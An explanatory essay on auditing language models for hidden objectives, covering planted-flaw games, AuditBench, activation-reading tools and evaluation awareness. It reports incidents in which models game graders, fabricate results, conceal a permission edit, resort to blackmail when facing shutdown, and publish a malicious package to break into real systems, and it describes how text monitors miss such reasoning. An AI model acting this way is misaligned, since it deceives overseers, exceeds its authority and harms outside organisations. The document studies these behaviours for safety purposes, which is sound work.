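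Blind audits come closer than any other evidence in this dispute to a trial of Amodei's "MRI for AI". The organisers know what the flaw is because they planted it, the auditors cannot tailor their methods to it, and anyone can count how often the auditors succeed. In a circuit study, by contrast, researchers usually choose which behaviour to explain and often have to judge whether their own explanation is satisfying.

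### The 2025 auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of getting high scores from its reward model, even by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. A reward model is the system that scores a model's answers during training.

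They planted the motive in two stages, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model. They first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others could do harm, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal the reason. To win, a team had to find the motive behind all these behaviors, so noticing chocolate in an unlikely recipe was not enough.

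Three of the four teams found the planted flaw, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). These three could examine the model's internals, including with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and could also search its training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model. Auditors therefore did better with more access, but because the winners had access to both the internals and the training data, we can't tell from this game how much the internals contributed.

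Google DeepMind's team praises the game as a proxy task that tests understanding. But it notes in a footnote that a small fraction of the data given to the auditors was obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions "amounted to a fancy semantic search" (a search by meaning instead of exact words). The team doubts that this would work on a real hidden goal, which is unlikely to come with documents that describe it.

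Later experiments support that caveat. AI agents playing the same game succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have served mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating data, or that SAEs may learn only concepts that appear often and directly in their training text. Either would be a serious weakness in an audit, where nobody knows in advance which documents to include.

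The number of teams is also very small. If $p$ is the true chance that a team with full access finds the motive, the chance that three out of three do is $p^3$. The lowest value of $p$ that gives this result at least a 5 percent chance is

$$p = 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.37$$

Three successes in three attempts are therefore compatible with a method that fails almost two-thirds of the time. Even this calculation depends on the teams being independent and equally skilled. It also doesn't cover other flaws, because all the teams examined the same model.

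### Replacing the auditors with agents

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh as often as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools won the same game 13 percent of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were both key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, which may have inflated its score.

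*AuditBench* extends the approach to 56 models. Most of their hidden behaviours are much narrower than the motive in the 2025 game. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They trained half the versions on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and the other half on documents that describe it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder method, in which the model imitates answers that don't reveal the behaviour, or a stronger one that also penalises confessions.

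The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each target and then submitted ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. The researchers compared 13 set-ups, running each one 16 times on every target, for a total of 11,648 audits. In the simplest set-up, the auditor could only chat with the target, and it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time.

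Black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, produced the three best results. All three used a helper model to write many varied prompts. The best tool scored 58.0 percent by having the target continue plain text outside the chat format, where it was no longer answering as an assistant. Having the target write the user's next message scored 53.2 percent, and supplying the first words of its answer scored 51.6 percent. Without the helper, these techniques did no better than chatting.

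The five white-box tools, which use a model's internals, were an SAE, two kinds of steering vector, a method that reads off the model's provisional next word at an earlier layer, and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of a white-box tool on success |
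|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | From 40.2 to 46.9 percent |
| Conversations | Milder | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

A tool can make an audit worse by distracting the auditor. One steering vector, meant to make the target model more honest, led models to produce false confessions to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, and the agent pursued those false leads. The agent succeeded only 22.3 percent of the time with that tool.

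SAEs gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. One model had a hidden opposition to AI regulation, and the agent found this flaw in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model. With an SAE, it saw features about regulation and criticism of government, which prompted it to ask about AI policy, and it found the flaw in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

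Another target model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The SAE highlighted features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have made better use of the clue, so the white-box tools' poor results may partly reflect the agent's limitations. The agent also needed a helper to use the black-box techniques well.

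Skeptics can fairly cite *AuditBench* as another case in which simpler methods worked better. One commenter on the post announcing *AuditBench* said it made them less keen to look for new white-box methods, but added that researchers had not yet explored much of the space. The black-box tools' advantage also depended on the training method. Plain text completion did best on models trained on documents, reaching 86.6 percent on those with the milder training against confession. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool of either kind beat chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. These results are the most worrying for anyone who hopes to catch a model that hides its aims well.

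A later paper, *Introspection Adapters* (2026), trains a small set of additional weights that makes a model report behaviours it has learned. These adapters outperformed every white-box and black-box method on the benchmark. They require access to the model's weights, but they do not explain how the model produces the behaviour.

### Turning activations into text

The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026 let auditors read descriptions of a model's activations in ordinary English. Each one uses three copies of the model under study:

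1. The target model reads a text and stays unchanged. The researchers record its activation $h$ at one token and one layer.
2. The verbaliser receives $h$ in its prompt, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description $z$ of a few hundred tokens.
3. The reconstructor, a copy cut off after the layer that produced $h$, reads only the description. A learned formula converts its final activation into an estimate $\hat{h}$ of the original.

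The two trained copies learn together to make the average reconstruction error small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the original activation as the target for each description. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement because its output is a sequence of separate word choices, which gradients can't pass back through. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to a better reconstruction.

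At first the researchers simply started from copies of the target, but the verbaliser had never seen an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. They now begin by having another Claude model guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and train both copies on those guesses. Reconstruction quality is the share of the variation in activations that the autoencoder accounts for:

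$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert_2^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.2, the score is 0.6. The initial training typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss doesn't require descriptions to be readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the descriptions' meaning.

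### The autoencoders as auditors

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on the flawed model from the 2025 game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. To avoid the earlier problem with SAEs, they trained the autoencoder and a comparison SAE only on general text. The auditor could win by showing that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

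Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time when they had the autoencoder. Without it, they won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found the habit labelled as a known reward-model bias.

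The autoencoder also raised agents' success rate when they could search all the training data, but the SAE again did not help. When agents could search only the pretraining text, which included the documents about the fictional study, the autoencoder added nothing, and the researchers considered it almost a distraction. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. They did better than agents with all the data, who tended to assume that the flaw came from later training and looked mainly there.

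This is stronger evidence for reading a model's internals than the original game, because it removes the shortcut Google DeepMind had criticised. But the agents still failed at least 85 percent of the time, and were not much better at finding the individual habits. If each audit had an independent 13 percent chance of success, ten audits would include at least one success about 75 percent of the time, but somebody would still have to tell the right report from the wrong ones.

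Prior knowledge also helped the researchers. They read activations from just before the middle of the model, where an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained at a later layer revealed some of the model's particular biases but not their common motive. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and training an autoencoder at every layer would take a great deal of compute.

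The verbaliser is also hard to interpret, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves call it a black box. It starts as a copy of the flawed model, so it already has some knowledge of the invented study and might add details that were not in the activation. That may not matter to someone who only wants to catch the flaw, but it is a serious problem for a researcher who wants a faithful account of one computation.

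### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was reading. Given a passage on Korean history, for example, the autoencoder named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the version for Claude Opus 4.6 was 64 percent accurate in its claims about themes, 28 percent in those about people or other entities, and 24 percent in those about details. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes, since a claim that appears at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true.

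All those figures concern claims that someone can check against the text. Claims about what the model secretly believes can't be checked this way, and nobody knows whether they are more or less reliable. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also discusses the opposite error, in which a description leaves out information that the activation contains. Such an omission could lead auditors to miss a flaw.

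*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also shows that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee truthful text. The researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started with Claude's ordinary guesses, and the other with guesses Claude had deliberately made false. After joint training, the first scored 0.70 on reconstruction and the second 0.68, although 99.3 percent of the second's claims were implausible. Even in the ordinary version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 percent during joint training.

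One likely explanation is that a few accurate words account for most of the reconstruction score. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when told to make up everything else, and that word may be enough for a fairly good reconstruction. The experiment used a small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents. Anthropic's own autoencoder was much more accurate but had a lower reconstruction score, 0.61, which is further evidence that the score is a poor measure of accuracy.

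### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

These results depend on how well a planted flaw represents a natural one. Researchers usually plant a flaw through a short burst of training on a single subject, which may leave an unusually clear trace. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates planted behaviours by comparing a model's weights before and after this training and keeping only the main direction of change. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that models with planted flaws may be easier to audit than ones whose problems emerged more diffusely. If a flaw developed over months of ordinary training, there may be no clean earlier version of the model to compare against.

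Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used a similar contrast in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They studied models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word, subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's, and had an autoencoder describe the difference. It recovered the word for most of the models, but a hidden word is far simpler than a hidden motive, and the method again needs the original model.

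Planted flaws also differ in strength, so an audit's success rate depends on the model being audited as well as the auditing tool, and a weak flaw can make auditors look worse than they are. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used criteria set in advance to filter the smaller models released with *AuditBench* by how clearly they showed their planted behaviour, and kept seven for their experiments. The main results used larger models, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the untrained original. Across 163 models with planted biases, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model put its bias into words and how often black-box audits succeeded.

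Kane and colleagues also tested their method on flaws that nobody had planted. They train a small, randomly chosen share of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. If the model already has a hidden tendency towards that behaviour, it should learn it quickly. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that caused this, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5 percent of the weights, the model reached 64 percent of its fully trained score for the false claims about code, and zero for the other two behaviours.

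The two absent behaviours serve as controls, which makes this an unusually useful test on a natural flaw. Its answer key is less certain than a planted one, because a failed search doesn't prove a behaviour is absent. The method also works only if the auditor already suspects the right behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not compared it with simpler methods in a realistic audit. Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders on natural flaws in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, but nobody had an answer key for that model.

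### What a convincing test would add

Every target in *AuditBench* has a planted flaw, and the scoring doesn't penalize wrong guesses. Someone who knew the 14 behaviours and submitted the same ten every time would succeed on 71 percent of the models without examining any of them. The agent didn't have that list, but the example shows why a test of a scan for flaws needs to include clean models and count false alarms. The clean models should also have some harmless extra training, because otherwise auditors could succeed just by detecting which models had been altered.

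In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two such models and trained three others to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide it. An automated agent tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor, given two hours to review the results, classified every model correctly. The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because clear evidence in single transcripts was lost among thousands of others.

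That audit relied on behaviour alone, so it shows what a simple method can do against a flaw that nobody tried to conceal. With only two clean models, it can establish little about false alarms. An auditor that wrongly accused 77 percent of clean models would still have about a 5 percent chance of clearing both.

Internal tools may have an advantage when a model conceals its flaw. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors looked for models that deliberately performed below their ability, and could not identify them with black-box access alone. SAEs looked promising, but only after the game had ended and the researchers knew which models were underperforming. The study had ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate a detection rate.

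A fair comparison also needs a black-box team with the same time, computing power and auditing skill as the white-box team. *Pando* (2026) explains that an internal tool may seem to reveal a secret when it has only led the auditor to ask better questions, which a black-box team could have asked too. *Pando* therefore controls whether its models explain their behaviour truthfully, falsely or not at all, and gives each method the same record of questions and answers. When the explanations were truthful, black-box prompting did at least as well as every white-box method.

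If white-box teams clearly won such a contest on models that lie about themselves, Hendrycks and Hiscott would have to account for a useful result that simpler methods could not match. If the white-box teams kept losing or tying, Anthropic might still build a reliable scan, but it would have little reason to credit interpretability for it.

The contest would have to be much larger than any game played by human auditors so far. To show with 95 percent confidence that a method catches at least 90 percent of flaws, auditors would need 29 successes in a row. To show that it wrongly flags no more than 5 percent of clean models, they would have to clear 59 clean models in a row. The planted flaws would also have to be of many different kinds, since finding 29 variants of a preference for chocolate would be very little evidence about whether the same auditors could find a plan to deceive.

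## Use on frontier models before and after release

Since 2025, Anthropic has used interpretability tools on models that it was about to release, and on a few that had already broken into other organisations' computers. These cases resemble Amodei's checkup more closely than auditing games do, because nobody planted the problems. However, this also means there are no known answers to check the findings against, so the credibility of each finding depends on the other evidence for it.

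### Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the thought of a test

A safety test shows little if the model behaves well because it detects the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote during tests that the scenario looked artificial. Before its release in 2025, Anthropic's researchers therefore examined how it would behave if it were less aware of being tested. They found directions in its activations that represent being in a test and suppressed them with steering. The measured rate of misbehaviour rose from 0 percent to roughly 8 percent.

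The steering itself might have caused the misbehaviour. Subtracting any large vector disturbs a model, and a disturbed model may do things it would never do in ordinary use. Researchers can test for this by subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size. If the misbehaviour rate stays near zero, that would rule out general damage. But a vector made by contrasting tests with real situations may also carry something like caution, and a less cautious model would misbehave more whether or not it took the scenario for a test.

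Researchers can run a similar experiment without touching the activations. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker describes deleting a model's written remarks about being in a test, after which it behaved covertly more often. Inserting such remarks from another transcript made it do so less often. These results support the idea that evaluation awareness restrains models. The effect was only partial, though, and one of the speaker's guesses is that some awareness remains after the visible remarks are deleted. If so, researchers have good reason to work on the model's internals as well.

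The problem had grown by early 2026. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary English, and found signs that the model also recognised tests without mentioning it. Apollo's experience supports the view that the model often recognised tests, but it can't confirm that the model also did so silently. The autoencoder for this model was also wrong about many of the details it reported, so a single description of hidden awareness is weak evidence.

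### Claude Mythos Preview's cover-up

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to a small group of customers. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an incident that researchers found in testing. The model inserted code into a file to give itself permission to edit something it wasn't supposed to touch. It then removed the traces and commented that it was only tidying up. Features for "concealment" and "strategic manipulation" were active at the time, and a tool that translates activations into text labelled the action a "cleanup to avoid detection".

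Two tools agreed here, and their readings count against the model's innocent explanation. But anyone who read the log closely would probably have doubted that explanation already. It's also hard to tell from a "concealment" feature whether a model intends to deceive or merely represents that its action hides something. The case would be stronger with a figure for how often the same features are active when a model deletes temporary files for good reasons.

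Tools that examine a model's internals have more to add when the model's text contains no clue. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy group, mentions a training episode in which the model reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the program grading it, but wrote none of this in its scratchpad. The institute adds that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model. Anthropic considered the final model greatly improved, though not entirely free of reckless and deceptive behaviour.

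### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic researchers introduced another tool, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It converts an activation into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, either now or later. An older method, the logit lens, takes an activation from the middle of the network and applies the model's last step to it, the one that scores possible next tokens. This works poorly in the earlier layers, where the model doesn't yet store information in the form that the last step uses. The Jacobian lens adds a translation:

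$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)$$

The researchers calculate how a tiny change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would alter the last layer's activation at $t$ and each later position $t'$. They average these effects over many positions in a thousand texts. The average is a matrix, $J_\ell$, that maps any activation from layer $\ell$ to its typical effect on the last layer. The model's rescaling step (norm) and scoring matrix ($W_U$) then convert that effect into a score for every token.

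The averaging matters because an activation can have effects that are specific to one text. For example, the concept of a spider should make the model more likely to say "8" in a question about how many legs a spider has, but not in a story about cobwebs. Over a thousand texts, such effects mostly cancel out, while the tendency to say "spider" remains.

The researchers tested the lens by swapping concepts. Each token has its own direction at each layer, so they could measure how strongly an activation pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant", then exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. After the swap, the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 6 instead of 8, although neither animal is named in the prompt. Across 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the expected new answer 70 percent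 of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The direction for "ant" might already contain a little of the answer "6", in which case the swap would show nothing about intermediate steps. To check, the researchers compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers. The animal swap took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17 percent, so the model seems to have used the animal before computing the number.

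The lens captures only a small part of each activation. Lens directions never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in whole activations. For many concepts, the researchers also recorded the activation after a request of the form "Tell me about" the concept, subtracted an average over other concepts, and split the result into a part made from 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variance, but it had a disproportionate effect on the model's answers. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the lens part for another item's put that item among the model's five most likely answers 59 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder.

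So neither the 6 to 7 percent nor the 59 percent measures how much of the model's thinking the lens captures. Some behaviour doesn't depend on the lens directions at all. The researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one while the model processed a Spanish passage. When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers call the processing behind the continuation automatic, and warn that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might also bypass the lens.

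The lens is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. When outside researchers tried it on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, the older logit lens did better at every layer of the small model and all but one layer of the medium model. Those models are tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about Claude, but it means the newer lens's advantage may not be general.

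### Blackmail and other audit cases

The lens also gave Anthropic another way to study evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5. In the test scenario, an AI assistant reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. As the model read the emails, before it had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and later "survival". It also showed "fake" and "fictional".

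The researchers ablated the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to tests, including "scenario", "simulation" and "fake". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 percent. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 in 180 runs to 13 in 180, or 7 percent. If the ablation had made no difference, and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the ablated half would be about one in 10,000. The runs came from only six prompts, though, so they are weaker evidence about other situations than the number of runs suggests.

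This experiment has a more specific form of the confound in the earlier steering experiment, because "fake" can refer to dishonesty as well as to artificial scenarios. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the same lens showed "fake" while the model was fabricating a software bug. Ablating the word might therefore have made Sonnet 4.5 worse at recognising dishonesty as well as tests. The transcripts suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, because the model began to treat the shutdown as a real threat, and in most runs it still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Ablating words about dishonesty separately from words about tests would be a good additional control.

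The fabricated bug is one of several cases the researchers took from the Opus 4.6 audit. After failing to find a real bug in an operating system's kernel, the model invented one. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model switched to inventing a bug, and "fake" before its text contained any word connected with deception. In another case, the model edited a score file instead of improving the system being scored, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false figures.

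These readings are plausible and sometimes striking, but anyone who read the transcripts would already know that the bug and the scores were false. Using the lens to find a problem in a transcript that nobody suspected would have been stronger evidence. The researchers did compare models with and without planted flaws. In the model from the 2025 auditing game, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even on a question about multiplication. They never appeared in a version without the hidden motive, and the logit lens showed neither word. But the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know this would have to pick them out of a list that also contained "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

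The researchers also used what they had learned from the lens to change a model's behavior. If a model reasons with concepts that it is ready to put into words, then changing what it would say on reflection should also change how it acts. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Ablating those concepts largely undid the improvement.

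This is rare evidence that an interpretability finding can suggest a training method that works. But if a company trains its models this way, the lens will show reassuring words partly because training put them there, which makes it a less independent check. Amodei wants to keep interpretability as a test set, and his reason applies here even though the researchers did not train directly on the lens's readings.

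### Counting awareness that the model doesn't mention

Anthropic's later system cards, the safety reports published with its models, rely less on single cases. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that interpretability analyses of Claude Mythos 5 indicated the model was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. The model also didn't always say so when it was aware of being graded. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, reports unstated awareness of grading in about 24 percent of training episodes in coding environments where cheating the grader was a particular risk. This awareness seems to have affected how the model presented its work, for example by leading it to add hedges, but not the code itself.

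For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, the company scored whole audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews a transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the internal readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, 43 percent scored 6 or higher, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

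These figures at least have a denominator, which most of the earlier findings lack. cheema's complaint is that they say almost nothing about how awareness changes behaviour, either in which direction or by how much. A little arithmetic shows why this matters. If $a$ is the share of transcripts in which the model takes the situation for a test, the misbehaviour rate that an audit measures is

$$r_{\text{measured}} = a\,r_{\text{aware}} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{unaware}}$$

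Suppose $a$ is 0.43 and, for illustration, the model misbehaves 7 percent of the time when unaware and never when aware. The audit would then measure a rate of 4 percent, while the rate in real use might be 7 percent. If awareness made no difference to behaviour, the audit would be accurate whatever the value of $a$. A reader who knows only the 43 percent can't tell which is the case. Steering a model away from evaluation awareness, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, gives at least a rough estimate of $r_{\text{unaware}}$.

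A model's comments about being tested aren't a safe substitute for these measurements. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, Mythos Preview made about 30 percent more of these comments than Opus 4.6 did in the automated audit. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them.

Awareness also doesn't always improve a model's behavior, since a model that treats everything around it as unreal may be less careful.

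### Break-ins during security exercises

That possibility became important in the summer of 2026. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had begun looking for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. In each case, an outside partner had built a hacking exercise and told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

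In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computer. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, and spent much of its time looking for an email account and phone number to register with. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that the internet it was using was a simulation.

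The July report largely took that reasoning at face value and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic withdrew this view in a longer assessment published in September. The company now thinks Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in a biased way and was reckless, and concedes that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

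Most of the evidence for the new view came from simple behavioural experiments. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence in isolation, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to be a sign of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1 percent of its actions. The researchers also replayed the point just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, adding signs that the target was real. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

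The researchers then used internal tools to test whether the model's stated belief was sincere. One was the template lens, which compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word. In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6 percent of token positions, compared with 8.2 percent in matched text. Natural language autoencoders gave descriptions such as "this is real" for 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called the environment simulated. The researchers excluded cases where the surrounding text raised the question of whether the environment was real.

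The figure of 44 out of 234 is hard to interpret. The autoencoders' descriptions are sometimes made up, and the environment was real, so a description might mention real websites because the activation represented ordinary facts about them rather than a doubt the model was suppressing. It would help to know how often the same tool produces "this is real" descriptions for an exercise that is simulated.

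The autoencoders also consistently described the model's answers to follow-up questions as rationalisations in 103 of 2,430 answers in which it called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. Anthropic notes that this could be innocent, since the model was writing an argument for continuing and the tool may only have described that argument. In a second model, an internal research system, the researchers found the same signal in 10 of 210 answers in which it carried on after saying it wouldn't attack real targets, but no reliable signal in answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

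Anthropic calls its findings from Mythos 5's internals "inconclusive on their own" but weakly suggestive, and says it trusts the chain of thought and answers to follow-up questions most. That seems fair, since the behavioural experiments would have been enough to overturn the July account. The internal tools addressed a narrower question about sincerity that behaviour alone can't settle, but they didn't settle it either. METR, an independent testing organisation, agreed to investigate the incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff, so Anthropic's interpretation should eventually get an outside check.

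### Why weaker chains of thought matter

Anthropic's preference for the chain of thought is awkward because the chain of thought had misled the company in July. When Anthropic tested new automated monitors that read models' reasoning, they caught the other incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5, because that model's reasoning also led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring.

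A model can also leave reasoning out of its written output. In one demonstration of the Jacobian lens, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The copied sentence contained no trace of the calculation, but the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". Opus 4.5 likewise answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, and 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens output in that order. These calculations are easy, but they show that a monitor that reads only the text can miss intermediate steps.

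Reading what a model writes is becoming a less reliable way to check its reasoning, because Mythos 5.2 is better at reasoning without written steps and GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor. If these trends continue, interpretability tools may become the only way to check some kinds of reasoning.

Internal tools will also become harder to check if models' written reasoning becomes less informative. In the blackmail experiment, one sign that the ablation had worked was that the model's written remarks about tests almost disappeared. Researchers would not have had this sign with a model that never wrote such remarks. Similarly, the readings from Mythos 5 are interesting because they disagree with a readable chain of thought. This is a strong argument for measuring the error rates of internal tools now, on models whose written reasoning is still informative, even if simpler methods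 currently do better.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Most of the detailed public cases come from Anthropic, and the other two companies' best-known work is different in kind. OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o in 2025 to study why training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer can make it misbehave much more widely. They found a feature for a "toxic persona" and could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by steering with it. They were experimenting on models they had deliberately trained on bad answers rather than auditing a model before release.

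Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini are designed to detect users' bad intentions rather than hidden problems in the model. Its researchers explained Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown without examining the model's internals. The difference between the companies may partly reflect how much each chooses to publish.

### Whether a release has depended on the findings

A company could show that it relies on interpretability by holding back a model because of an interpretability finding. Anthropic doesn't appear to have done so publicly. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low. The report cited "limited" interpretability work on recent models as further reassurance that they had no hidden harmful goals, but its argument relied much more on experience with earlier models, monitoring and security.

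Anthropic did raise its alignment risk rating in September, from very low to low, in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents, which it had found by searching transcripts, but still released the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is still low for the next version. But he describes Anthropic's assessments against its risk thresholds as ultimately based on "vibes", and for biological threats he asks what result would have crossed the threshold. The same question applies to hidden evaluation awareness, since outsiders can't tell what percentage would be unacceptable if 43 percent is acceptable.

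Engineers may still have used internal findings in less visible ways, for example to identify what to fix between an early version of a model and the final one. Anthropic's shift towards near-term safety work in interpretability suggests that it finds the results useful. But outsiders cannot easily verify how useful they are inside the company, particularly when it also builds the model, chooses the tool, picks the examples and decides what to publish.

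### Diagnosis, control or anecdote

Supporters can reasonably describe the work on evaluation awareness as a diagnosis. Researchers suspected that models behaved well in tests partly because they recognised they were being tested, intervened on that suspected cause, and exposed misbehaviour that ordinary testing had missed. Two methods gave similar results on Sonnet 4.5, 8 percent with steering and 7 percent with the lens, but the tests were different and the agreement may be a coincidence. This case has the best causal evidence of those discussed here.

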